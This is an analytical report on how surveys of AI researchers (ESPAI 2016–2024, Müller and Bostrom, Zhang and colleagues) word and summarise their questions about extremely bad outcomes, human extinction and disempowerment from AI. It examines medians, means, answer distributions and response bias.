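# How surveys of AI researchers separate extremely bad outcomes from human extinction

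## The surveys, their questions and their terms

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a survey of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will outperform people at various kinds of work, how quickly AI will advance, and whether it will be good or bad for humanity.

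News coverage tends to reduce the answers about consequences to one number. For example, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by describing the 5% as the chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The article covers the 2023 wave, in which no question used that wording. Respondents gave one probability for outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and another for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Extinction is only an example in the first phrase, while in the second it is one of two alternatives, the other of which people could survive. The idea of AI becoming uncontrollable appeared in only one of the three versions of the second question.

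So a respondent who answered 5% may have been thinking of everyone dying, of people surviving without any say over their future, or of a mixture of the two. What the surveys can show about that mixture depends on who answered, exactly what they read, and how AI Impacts combined thousands of answers into one figure.

### Four waves

For each wave, AI Impacts lists researchers who published at chosen venues, searches for their email addresses and writes to everyone it can reach. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences. From 2023 it also included three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR.

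| Wave | Fieldwork | Venues | Invited | Analysed | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | — | 352 | above 15% |
| 2022 | about August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | about 4,300 | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 11–24 October 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 1,580 | 10% |

The numbers of respondents come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' page presenting its 2024 results. The response rates for 2016 and 2022 are rough. In *FAQ*, a long reply to critics of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) says that the 2016 rate was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate, and that in 2022 about 17% usually responded after several reminders. The figure of 4,300 invitations is the 738 responses divided by 17%, rounded.

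According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 1,607 of the 20,066 messages sent that October bounced or failed, and the 15% response rate is a share of the remaining 18,459. As a share of everyone on the list, it would be just under 14%. Anyone who answered at least one question counted as a respondent, though 95% of them reached the end. For 2024, the Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports 2,052 responses, the basis for the 10% response rate. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents. It published the results in September 2026, about 21 months after respondents answered, so even the newest wave records opinion at the end of 2024.

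AI Impacts' 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people with strong views about danger would have less reason to opt in or out. The project also tested payment by offering money to one random group of 1,003 authors and none to another group of the same size. It compared the response rates after four days and then decided to pay everyone $50.

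The questions have hardly changed since 2016. AI Impacts added some in later waves and made small edits to keep others up to date. Answers can therefore be compared across years, but with caution, because AI Impacts surveyed a much wider pool of authors in 2023.

### The five-category question

The older of the two questions about very bad outcomes has been in the survey since 2016. It relies on the survey's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the 2023 wave, reproduces that definition: HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to disregard tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. They are also to consider what is feasible, not what firms or governments have adopted,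 so HLMI could exist while most people still had jobs.

Respondents then assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They do this by dividing 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good", for which the survey gives fast-growing human flourishing as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and, on the negative side, "on balance bad", none of which comes with an example.

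Each respondent's shares must add up to 100%, so they form a small probability distribution. It is the closest thing in the survey to a severity distribution, which shows how someone spreads probability over harms of different sizes.

The term "extremely bad" is only loosely defined. Respondents rate the overall value of the long-run future, not the size of any particular event. Suppose a respondent expects an AI-related disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people, followed by recovery and centuries of prosperity. She could reasonably rate that future "on balance good". Another respondent, who expects the same disaster without the prosperity, might choose "on balance bad" or "extremely bad", and the survey does not define the boundary between those two. The only guide is the example in brackets, "e.g. human extinction". Some people will read it as the standard an outcome has to meet,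 and others as the worst member of a broad class.

### The direct question and its three wordings

In 2022 AI Impacts added a question that describes the outcome more specifically. It has three wordings, all of which begin "What probability do you put on" and ask about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The stated cause varies, and one wording adds a time limit. The names in the first column of the table are labels added for convenience, which respondents did not see.

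| Question | Cause | Time limit | Assumes HLMI? | In use since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-category | the existence of HLMI | none ("in the long run") | yes | 2016 |
| Direct, general wording | "future AI advances" | none | no | 2022 |
| Direct, loss-of-control wording | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | no | 2022 |
| Direct, hundred-year wording | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | no | 2023 |

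The first difference is that the five-category question assumes HLMI will exist, so respondents who doubt this have to set their doubt aside. Their answers to the direct question should reflect that doubt, as well as any danger from AI that falls short of HLMI. For example, a respondent might think that HLMI has a 60% chance of ever existing, and that extinction or disempowerment has a 10% chance if it does and a 1% chance, from weaker AI, if it does not. Her answer to the direct question's general wording should be 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1%, or 6.4%. If she regards extinction and disempowerment as the only "extremely bad" outcomes, her answer to the five-category question should be 10%, which is consistent with the 6.4%.

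The wordings also differ in the causes they cover. If a terrorist group used an AI system to design a pathogen and the pathogen killed everyone, AI advances would have contributed to human extinction, but the system would have done what its users wanted. The general wording covers that case, but on a natural reading the loss-of-control wording does not. The hundred-year wording covers every cause but only extinction within a hundred years, which should mainly affect the answers of people who expect the danger to come later.

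The general wording therefore covers everything the other two cover, and more, so a consistent respondent would never give either of the narrower wordings a higher probability than the general one. Consistency doesn't require a particular order between the answers to the direct question and the five-category question, because the five-category question has a different condition and a vaguer outcome.

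### Who saw which question

Most ESPAI questions go to only a fraction of the respondents, because the survey has too many for one person to answer in a reasonable time. The questions about extinction are an exception. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned everyone the five-category question and one randomly chosen wording of the direct question. About half received the general wording and about a quarter received each of the other two. The counts in Grace and colleagues are consistent with this, with 2,704 people answering the five-category question, 1,321 the general wording, 661 the loss-of-control wording and 655 the hundred-year wording. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of all respondents, answered one of the three wordings.

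The "n = 655" beside one wording covers only a quarter of the researchers because the other three quarters received a different wording. A reader who sees only that figure could conclude that the rest refused to answer a question about extinction. Grace reports that critics have made roughly this mistake.

Fewer respondents answered these questions in 2022. Of that year's 738 respondents, 559 answered the five-category question, 149 the general wording of the direct question and 162 its loss-of-control wording. The direct question therefore received far fewer answers in its first year than in its second. Portfolio reports that the three wordings together received 1,489 answers from 1,580 respondents in 2024.

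Each respondent sees only one of the three wordings, so AI Impacts cannot check whether an individual is consistent. But it assigns the wordings at random, so the three groups should hold much the same beliefs on average, and if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Respondents may have properly taken into account that the wordings describe somewhat different events. Alternatively, there may be a wording effect in the strict sense, a difference that comes from how the question is phrased and not from what respondents believe. Either explanation fits a lower figure for a narrower wording, but a higher figure for a narrower wording is hard to explain by the first.

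The direct question comes near the end for every respondent, after the five-category question. By then, all respondents have seen human extinction given as an example of an extremely bad result. About half also rate more everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentions extinction.

### Extinction, disempowerment and irreversible outcomes

ESPAI defines HLMI with some care but does not define extinction or disempowerment, so respondents supply their own meanings. Comparing their answers with those of other studies requires fixed meanings.

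*Literal extinction* here means the death of all humans, though some studies also count humanity as extinct if the number of survivors falls below a stated threshold. *Disempowerment* means a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its own future. People may survive it, perhaps in large numbers and even in comfort, but they can no longer change the course of events. An *irreversible outcome* is either extinction or disempowerment. A *survivable disaster* is harm on a very large scale from which humanity could recover. For example, a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a survivable disaster if societies rebuilt afterwards.

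The number of deaths is a poor guide to which category an outcome belongs in, because disempowerment might be irreversible even if few people died, and humanity might recover from a war that killed a billion people.

The direct question is about irreversible outcomes. The word "permanent" excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, and "similarly" means that the disempowerment must be about as permanent and severe as extinction. Grace explains that the survey team chose the broader phrase deliberately, because it was interested in scenarios that are "effectively the end of humanity" whether or not everyone dies. She acknowledges that the answers therefore do not show how much probability respondents put on literal extinction. An answer of 10% could mean 9% extinction and 1% disempowerment, or the reverse, because respondents did not give the two figures separately.

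The phrase "disempowerment of the human species" is also unclear about whether it covers a dictator who uses AI to make his rule permanent. Nearly all of humanity would have lost control of its future, but one person or a small circle would have kept it. Under the general wording, respondents have to decide for themselves whether this counts. The loss-of-control wording probably excludes it, because the dictator's AI obeys him.

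The survey's publications do not always use the longer phrase. In their paper, Grace and colleagues discuss the answers to the direct question under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", and AI Impacts files the same answers under "Human extinction".

### Median and mean

The 5% in the headline is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The two can be far apart when a few people give very high answers. For example, if five respondents put the probability of some terrible outcome at 1%, 2%, 4%, 13% and 80%, the median is 4% and the mean is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers.

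If the most worried respondent lowered their answer from 80% to 30%, the mean would fall from 20% to 10%, and the median would stay at 4%. If someone who wrote 1% but meant one in a million corrected their answer, the median would again stay at 4%, and the mean would fall only from 20% to 19.8%.

Both figures are correct, but each has a limitation. The median is the middle respondent's answer, so it doesn't show how worried the most worried are. The mean includes every answer, so a minority of respondents can account for most of it. A third summary, the share of respondents who gave at least a certain probability, avoids both problems but depends on the threshold chosen. Of the five invented respondents, two (40%) gave at least 10%, but only one (20%) gave at least 25%.

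In the five-category question, each respondent's five shares add up to 100%, so the five means do too, but the five medians may not. This is because the respondent who gave the median answer for one category is usually not the one who gave it for another. The five medians are therefore not necessarily a probability distribution, and it may be that no respondent gave all five of those answers.

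## Answers to the question that sorts outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad

The five-category question is older than ESPAI. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). ESPAI kept the names of all five categories and changed only the text in brackets. In the original, only the worst category had bracketed text, "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

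Asking researchers for numbers was an improvement on asking them to describe the risk in words. Müller and Bostrom recount that in the early 1970s the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, some of whom answered a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. We can't tell from these answers whether "substantial" meant 5% or 50%.

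### Müller and Bostrom's results

Müller and Bostrom sent 549 invitations to four groups and received 170 responses. Two groups had attended conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad abilities like those of people. The third group were members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth were the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. The table gives the mean probability for each category, in per cent.

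| Group | Responses | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Greek association | 26 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| Most-cited authors | 29 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 170 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

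Müller and Bostrom add the last two columns together and report that experts see a 31% chance of a bad or extremely bad result. But the overall figure of 18% for the worst category depends heavily on who replied. The conference groups supplied 115 of the 170 responses. Weighted by group size, their mean was about 22%, compared with about 7% for the other two groups.

Müller and Bostrom describe this as a gap between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, which is odd because they also write that the vast majority of the AGI participants do technical work. The split fits at least as well with a difference between conference attendees and the other respondents. The attendees knew who was asking, because Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, and they had already chosen to spend several days on the subject. Response rates were 49% and 65% for the conference groups, compared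 with 10% for the Greek association and 29% for the most-cited authors.

The invitation may also have put some people off. The letter to the most-cited authors said that Bostrom would use the results in his forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, whereas AI Impacts left risk out of its 2023 invitation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the first conference, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses. They compared only the dates these three gave for HLMI, which doesn't show whether people who stayed away were less worried.

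ESPAI invites researchers based on their publications, so its respondents are most comparable to the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. Those two groups together had only 55 respondents, and Müller and Bostrom published no medians for this question. Müller and Bostrom's results therefore cannot show whether the typical researcher in 2013 would have answered 5%, as in later surveys.

### From "existential catastrophe" to "e.g. human extinction"

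In Bostrom's other work, an existential catastrophe is an event that either ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. By that definition, the original worst category matches the outcomes this report calls irreversible. But the questionnaire defined only HLMI. People attending a conference on the risks of AGI probably knew what Bostrom meant, but a Greek specialist in logic programming, for example, could easily have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean only extinction.

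Still, the brackets in the original stated what the category was. In ESPAI they contain one example of what belongs in it, and an example does not set a boundary. Consider three futures:

- Everyone dies. This belongs in the worst category under either label.
- People survive, but machines run the world and nobody can ever take it back. This is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. An ESPAI respondent has to decide whether it is bad enough to stand beside extinction.
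- HLMI leaves most people much poorer for several generations, with humans still in charge and able to change course. This is not an existential catastrophe, so under the original label it would go under "on balance bad". An ESPAI respondent could call it extremely bad without misreading anything.

The new label could therefore raise answers if respondents include futures like the third, or lower them if respondents leave out futures like the second. Nobody can correct for the change without knowing how many respondents do each.

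The two surveys also define HLMI differently. Müller and Bostrom define it as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". ESPAI's definition is much more demanding, since it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent who believes that danger grows with ability should therefore assign more probability to the worst category under ESPAI's definition, even if that category had the same label in both surveys.

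Grace (2022) of AI Impacts wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness in the question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she added the direct question about extinction or disempowerment that year.

### Results from 2016 to 2023

The answers below are for the two ends of the scale, which AI Impacts has focused on in its reports. The 2022 figures come from Grace and from Grace and colleagues. Grace and colleagues also give the figures for 2016 and 2023.

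| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, mean | — | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents giving "extremely bad" 0% | — | 25% | at most 36% |
| Respondents giving it at least 5% | — | — | 58% |
| Respondents giving it at least 10% | — | 48% | 38% |
| Respondents giving it at least 25% | — | — | about 10% |

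In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst category, so at most 36% can have given the worst category zero probability. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the 2024 wave's answers to the direct question but not to this one.

The most quoted result is that the median for the worst category has stayed at 5%. This stability makes opinion look more settled than it was. People asked for a probability tend to give round numbers, so a median usually stays at one round number for a while and then jumps to the next. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave the worst category at least 10%. If another three in every hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%. In 2023, the same change would have required more than twelve in every hundred to answer differently.

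Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for the worst category fell from 14% to 9%, a change that the median does not show, and the share of respondents giving that category at least 10% fell by ten percentage points. A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, it is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two samples).

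Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the venues AI Impacts added in 2023 held similar opinions to those from the two original conferences, so there is little sign that the wider pool brought in less worried people. They also found that seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes.

According to Grace and colleagues, the mean probability of extreme outcomes fell slightly at both ends of the scale, so respondents moved some of their probability towards the middle rather than simply becoming more optimistic. They also brought forward the date by which they saw an even chance of HLMI, from 2060 to 2047. The two changes are compatible, because respondents answer the five-category question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, regardless of when it arrives. It is harder to explain why answers to the direct question barely moved in the same period.

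Between 2016 and 2022, the median for "extremely good" halved, from 20% to 10%, while the median for "extremely bad" did not change. Grace and colleagues conclude that researchers became somewhat less optimistic. That seems fair, but it rests on a median that may have jumped between round numbers, as described above.

### How the answers spread out in 2023

The shares in the table, one of which comes from Grace and colleagues' 2024 preprint, are enough to sort the 2023 respondents into four bands by the probability they gave the worst category:

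| Probability given to "extremely bad" | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | about 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | about 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | about 28% |
| 25% or more | about 10% |

The median answer, 5%, falls in the second band, which has fewer respondents than any band except the last. Most researchers gave a different figure. More than two in five gave less than 5%, and nearly two in five gave at least 10%.

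The bands also limit how much of the 9% mean can come from the most worried tenth of respondents. Each of them gave at least 25%, so together they contribute at least 2.5 of the 9 points. The two middle bands contribute at least 3.8 points, because 20% of respondents gave at least 5% and another 28% gave at least 10%. That leaves at most 5.2 points for the top tenth, so their share of the mean is between a quarter and three fifths.

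An answer of 0% is hard to interpret. The respondent might believe that HLMI could not possibly turn out extremely badly, or might put the chance at one in a thousand and see no point in typing a decimal. Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey could not enter a decimal, because they picked each probability from a menu in steps of 1%. The quarter of ESPAI respondents who answered 0% in 2022 probably included people of both kinds, and the difference matters for an outcome as serious as extinction.

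### Zhang and colleagues' lower figure

One other large survey has asked AI researchers nearly the same thing. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 524 of them took part, a response rate of about 20%. They published the results in 2022. Grace and colleagues report the median for each category:

| | Extremely good | On balance good | More or less neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
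|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |

The 20% for the best category equals ESPAI's 2016 median. The 2% for the worst category is less than half the figure ESPAI found in each wave from 2016 to 2023.

The sample doesn't obviously explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues drew on the same two conferences as ESPAI did in 2016 and 2022, and their response rate was similar. The labels, as Grace and colleagues quote them, are also the same as ESPAI's. But according to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which describes that year's wave, Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so much of their data is not directly comparable with ESPAI's. The definition matters a great deal in this question because respondents are rating the consequences of whatever it describes, and they have less reason to expect a less capable machine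 to end humanity.

Researchers may have been less worried in 2019, but concern would have had to fall by more than half in three years and return to exactly its old level in the next three. The changed definition seems a simpler explanation. A modest difference in how people understood the question could have produced Zhang and colleagues' result. If about eight in every hundred respondents to the 2023 survey had answered 2% instead of 5%, ESPAI's median would have fallen below 5%. This is a reason not to treat either 2% or 5% as a precise measurement of what the field believes.

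### Optimism and concern in the same people

Each respondent gives a probability for all five categories, and the median for one category doesn't show how individuals combined them. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Grace and colleagues call them net optimists, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

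A net optimist can still give extremely bad outcomes a substantial probability. For example, a respondent might answer 30% extremely good, 35% on balance good, 15% neutral, 10% on balance bad and 10% extremely bad. She is a net optimist by a wide margin, because she gives good outcomes 65% and bad ones 20%, but she also thinks there is a one in ten chance that HLMI will lead to something on the scale of human extinction. The term "net optimist" describes which side of the scale has more probability, without considering how good or bad the outcomes would be.

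The published percentages also show that more than half of the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were net optimists, meaning they expected HLMI to turn out well on balance. Net optimists made up 68% of all respondents, and 48% of them gave the worst category at least 5%. They therefore account for about 33% of all respondents, out of the 58% who gave that category at least 5%.

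AI Impacts writes that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". This is true if any probability above zero counts as a concern, since 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. It is too strong if the threshold is 5%, because only 48% of net optimists gave the worst category at least that much. Net optimists were also less likely to reach this threshold than the other respondents, of whom about 78% did.

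The overlap probably arises because respondents disagree about how much HLMI will change the world, as well as about whether the change will be good. Those who expect it to transform the world will put a lot of probability on both extremes, while those who expect it to matter about as much as earlier technologies will favor the middle of the scale. The slight fall at both extremes between 2022 and 2023 fits this explanation, since respondents may have come to expect somewhat smaller effects without becoming more or less optimistic about whether they would be good.

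The question's format may also contribute, because five empty boxes that must add up to 100% encourage people to put something in each, including some who would never have mentioned extinction unprompted. This can't be the whole explanation, because 36% of respondents left at least one of the two extremes at zero. But the format is a reason for caution about small entries such as 1% or 2%, which might reflect the layout of the question more than a considered view.

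Grace and colleagues conclude from the range of answers that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that such outcomes are either certain or implausible. The answers support that conclusion, but they would look much the same if most respondents had little evidence and were guessing. The researchers also warn that expertise in AI doesn't make someone a good forecaster.

A survey that asks people to choose a single label cannot show this overlap. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 poll by the research firm Generation Lab, which asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". It found that 20% were extremely optimistic, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. The 72% on the optimistic side is close to ESPAI's 68%, although the two surveys questioned different people. But a professor who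 was hopeful overall and also saw a one in ten chance of extinction could not have reported the second belief, and would have been counted as somewhat optimistic.

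## Answers to the direct question about extinction or disempowerment

Grace added the direct question in 2022 because the label "extremely bad" had proved ambiguous. Grace and colleagues also used more than one wording to find out which scenarios concern respondents most and how much phrasing affects their answers.

A question about extinction alone would have been even clearer, but it would have missed futures in which people survive but have no control, which Grace also wanted to count. Grace argues that for many purposes the difference between extinction and an equally severe loss of control doesn't matter. That is reasonable if the purpose is to learn whether researchers think AI could do permanent damage, but less so if it is to learn whether they expect everyone to die. Grace accepts that reducing the result to a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

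AI Impacts used three wordings that vary the cause and the time limit, but all of them describe the same outcome, extinction or disempowerment. If it had asked one random group about extinction alone, comparing that group's answers with the others' would have shown how much the words about disempowerment add to the probabilities respondents give.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

The table shows the answers to the general wording, which covers "future AI advances" without a time limit. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the mean.

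| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 149 | 1,321 | — |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points | — |
| Width of the middle half of answers | 19 points | 19 points | — |

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, which criticizes how AI Impacts framed the question, reports that half of respondents in the 2023 survey gave a probability of 5% or more. This fairly describes the median, but the mean was more than three times as high.

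The answers from 2022 and 2023 are almost identical, even though the mean for the worst category of the five-category question fell from 14% to 9% in the same period. The small sample in 2022 can't explain this contrast. With only 149 answers, the 2022 mean has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a real change of two or three points could have gone unnoticed. But if the true mean had also fallen by five points, an observed rise of half a point would have been very unlikely.

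Portfolio also reports that the 1,489 people who answered one of the three wordings in 2024 gave a mean probability of 18.2%. Of these, 51% put it at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the same number of answers. Both are press accounts of AI Impacts' results, so their agreement makes a copying error less likely but doesn't add independent evidence.

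### Why the median doubled and the mean barely moved

As in the five-category question, most respondents give round numbers, so many answers are 5% or 10% and few fall in between. A median that rises above 5% will therefore tend to jump to 10%.

By 2023 the median for the general wording was already close to jumping from 5% to 10%. Across the three wordings, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The share for the general wording must have been below half, because its median was 5%. So at most nine more respondents in every hundred would have had to move from 5% to 10% for the median to double. If nine had done so and no other answers had changed, the mean would have risen by only 0.45 percentage points.

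The mean for the general wording rose by 2.1 points, so that can't be the full explanation. Some respondents must have given higher answers elsewhere on the scale. For example, if another four in every hundred had answered 50% instead of 10%, the mean would have risen by 1.6 points without changing the median.

The combined median narrowly reached 10%. Of the 1,489 people who answered, 51% gave at least 10%, which is between 752 and 766 people, depending on how the percentage was rounded. The median is the 745th answer in order, so it would have fallen below 10% if between 8 and 22 of the people who gave at least 10% had written 5% instead. A headline that researchers' estimate of the risk had doubled would therefore depend on those few answers.

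The mean is a better guide to how much opinion changed. Combining the 2023 means for the three wordings in the same way gives about 16.6%, compared with 18.2% in 2024. If the 2024 answers were about as spread out as before, that difference is roughly twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in twenty. Concern therefore probably rose, but by about a tenth rather than doubling.

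Respondents also came to expect HLMI sooner. Portfolio reports that the date by which they saw an even chance of it moved from 2047 to 2042. Between 2022 and 2023, the date had moved thirteen years earlier while the answers to the direct question stayed the same. The move to 2042 therefore may not explain the change in those answers, though people who expect powerful machines sooner might expect less time to make them safe.

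### How the answers to the general wording spread out

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports the spread of the 1,321 answers to the general wording in 2023. They ranged from 0% to 100%, or from 0% to 70% after excluding the lowest and highest 5% of answers. So at least one respondent in twenty gave a probability of zero or very close to it, and about one in twenty, or some 66 people, gave 70% or more.

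The median answer was 5%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points. The only pair of commonly used answers that fits this span is 1% and 20%. If those were the boundaries, they and the median divide the respondents into four equal groups. The last column of the table shows how many points each group can have contributed to the mean of 16.2%.

| Respondents, from least to most worried | Answers | Points of the mean |
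|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0% to 1% | 0 to 0.25 |
| Second quarter | 1% to 5% | 0.25 to 1.25 |
| Third quarter | 5% to 20% | 1.25 to 5 |
| Fourth quarter | 20% to 100% | 9.7 to 14.7 |

The most worried quarter of respondents therefore accounts for at least 60% of the mean. Their average answer was between 39% and 59%. The less worried half contributed at most 1.5 percentage points. The 16% mean combines a large group who think the risk is small with a smaller group who think it is close to 50%, so "AI researchers put the risk at 16%" describes hardly anyone in the survey.

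The same respondents answered the five-category question, where the median for the worst category was also 5% but the mean was 9%. The answers differed mainly in how many people gave very high probabilities. About a quarter gave at least 20% on the direct question, while only about one in ten gave the worst category 25% or more.

Some critics suspect that people who write 5% mean something far smaller, such as one in a million, because they aren't used to thinking about tiny probabilities. Grace replies that someone who believed the risk was that small would naturally write 0% or 1%, and that the objection makes the many answers of 10% and 50% hard to explain. Her reply is convincing against the one-in-a-million objection, but weaker against a milder one, that people who would say 2% or 3% after some thought write 5% because it's a familiar number.

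Grace thinks that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. This does not affect the median and barely affects the mean, because the lowest quarter of answers adds at most a quarter of a percentage point to it. It matters more for estimating how many researchers dismiss the risk entirely.

### Whether worried researchers answered more often

About 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took its survey in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the results would make the field look more worried than it is.

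Response rates like these are common for large surveys. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. ESPAI's response rate was therefore not unusually low, but its results could still be biased if the researchers who responded differed from those who didn't.

The bias could enter at several stages, starting with the invitation. In 2023 it mentioned only "the future of AI progress", but recipients could have guessed more because the email listed some of the organizers and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long concerned with AI risk. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8–9% before later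 reminders. This suggests that the logos made little difference, but Grace changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and doesn't claim this was a careful experiment.

About 15% of the people who looked at the survey questions in 2023 left without answering any. They could see at most the first three pages, and only the third mentions human extinction, so few of them can have left because of that mention.

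Very little bias could enter after the first answer, because 95% of respondents reached the end and almost everyone who saw a question answered it. Grace considers the worst case for the direct question, in which the 5% who dropped out and the 5% of the remainder who skipped the question were the least worried people. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

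The remaining worry is that people who never opened the survey might have answered differently. Grace's main evidence against this is that respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median answer of 5%, the same as all respondents. The survey's example of "a little" is that the subject "has come up in conversation a few times". Grace argues that people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they feel strongly about it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about it "a great deal", so enthusiasts can't have made up much of the sample.

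Respondents who had thought about the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Thinking about the risk could make people more worried, or worried people could think about it more. An appendix table in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues has figures that cannot be right and that make the link look much stronger. It shows 71% of the people who had thought more giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10% in the five-category question, but another table in the appendix gives that group a median of 5% for the same category. If 71% had answered above 10%, the median would also be above 10%.

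Grace and colleagues also compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't, using public information about their careers. Researchers in industry responded at 61% of the base rate, women at 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations at 69%, and people in Asia at 84%. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so their lower response rate may have slightly raised the survey's risk estimates. People who had studied in Asia gave a median answer of 10% to the direct question, compared with 5% for those who had studied in North America or Europe, so the lower response rate in Asia may have reduced the estimates. Respondents in industry and in academia both had a median of 5%.

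#### What the checks cannot exclude

Public records show where someone works, but not how worried that person is about AI. The comparison with non-respondents could therefore miss a bias if, within each group, people's opinions affected whether they responded. The answers of people who had thought little about the subject can't rule out this bias, because those people also chose to respond. A researcher who has given AI risk little thought because she finds the idea silly may be less likely to take the survey than one who has given it little thought because she is busy.

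A fairly small difference between more and less worried researchers in their willingness to respond would be enough to affect the median. In 2023, 58% of respondents to the five-category question gave its worst category a probability of at least 5%. Suppose that only half of all the researchers invited held that view. If 17.4% of them responded, compared with 12.6% of the other half, the overall response rate would still be 15% and the respondents would still split 58 to 42. Any larger gap would mean that the true median was below 5%. Differences of this size do occur, for example between industry and academia or between men and women. But the median would probably fall only to the next common answers, such as 2% or 3%, which would hardly show that researchers consider the risk negligible.

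The mean is more sensitive to response bias, because most of it comes from a quarter of the respondents. If people who answered at least 20% to the general wording of the direct question were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, correcting for this would reduce the mean from 16.2% to between 10% and 13%. There is no evidence that the bias was that large, but none of the checks rules it out.

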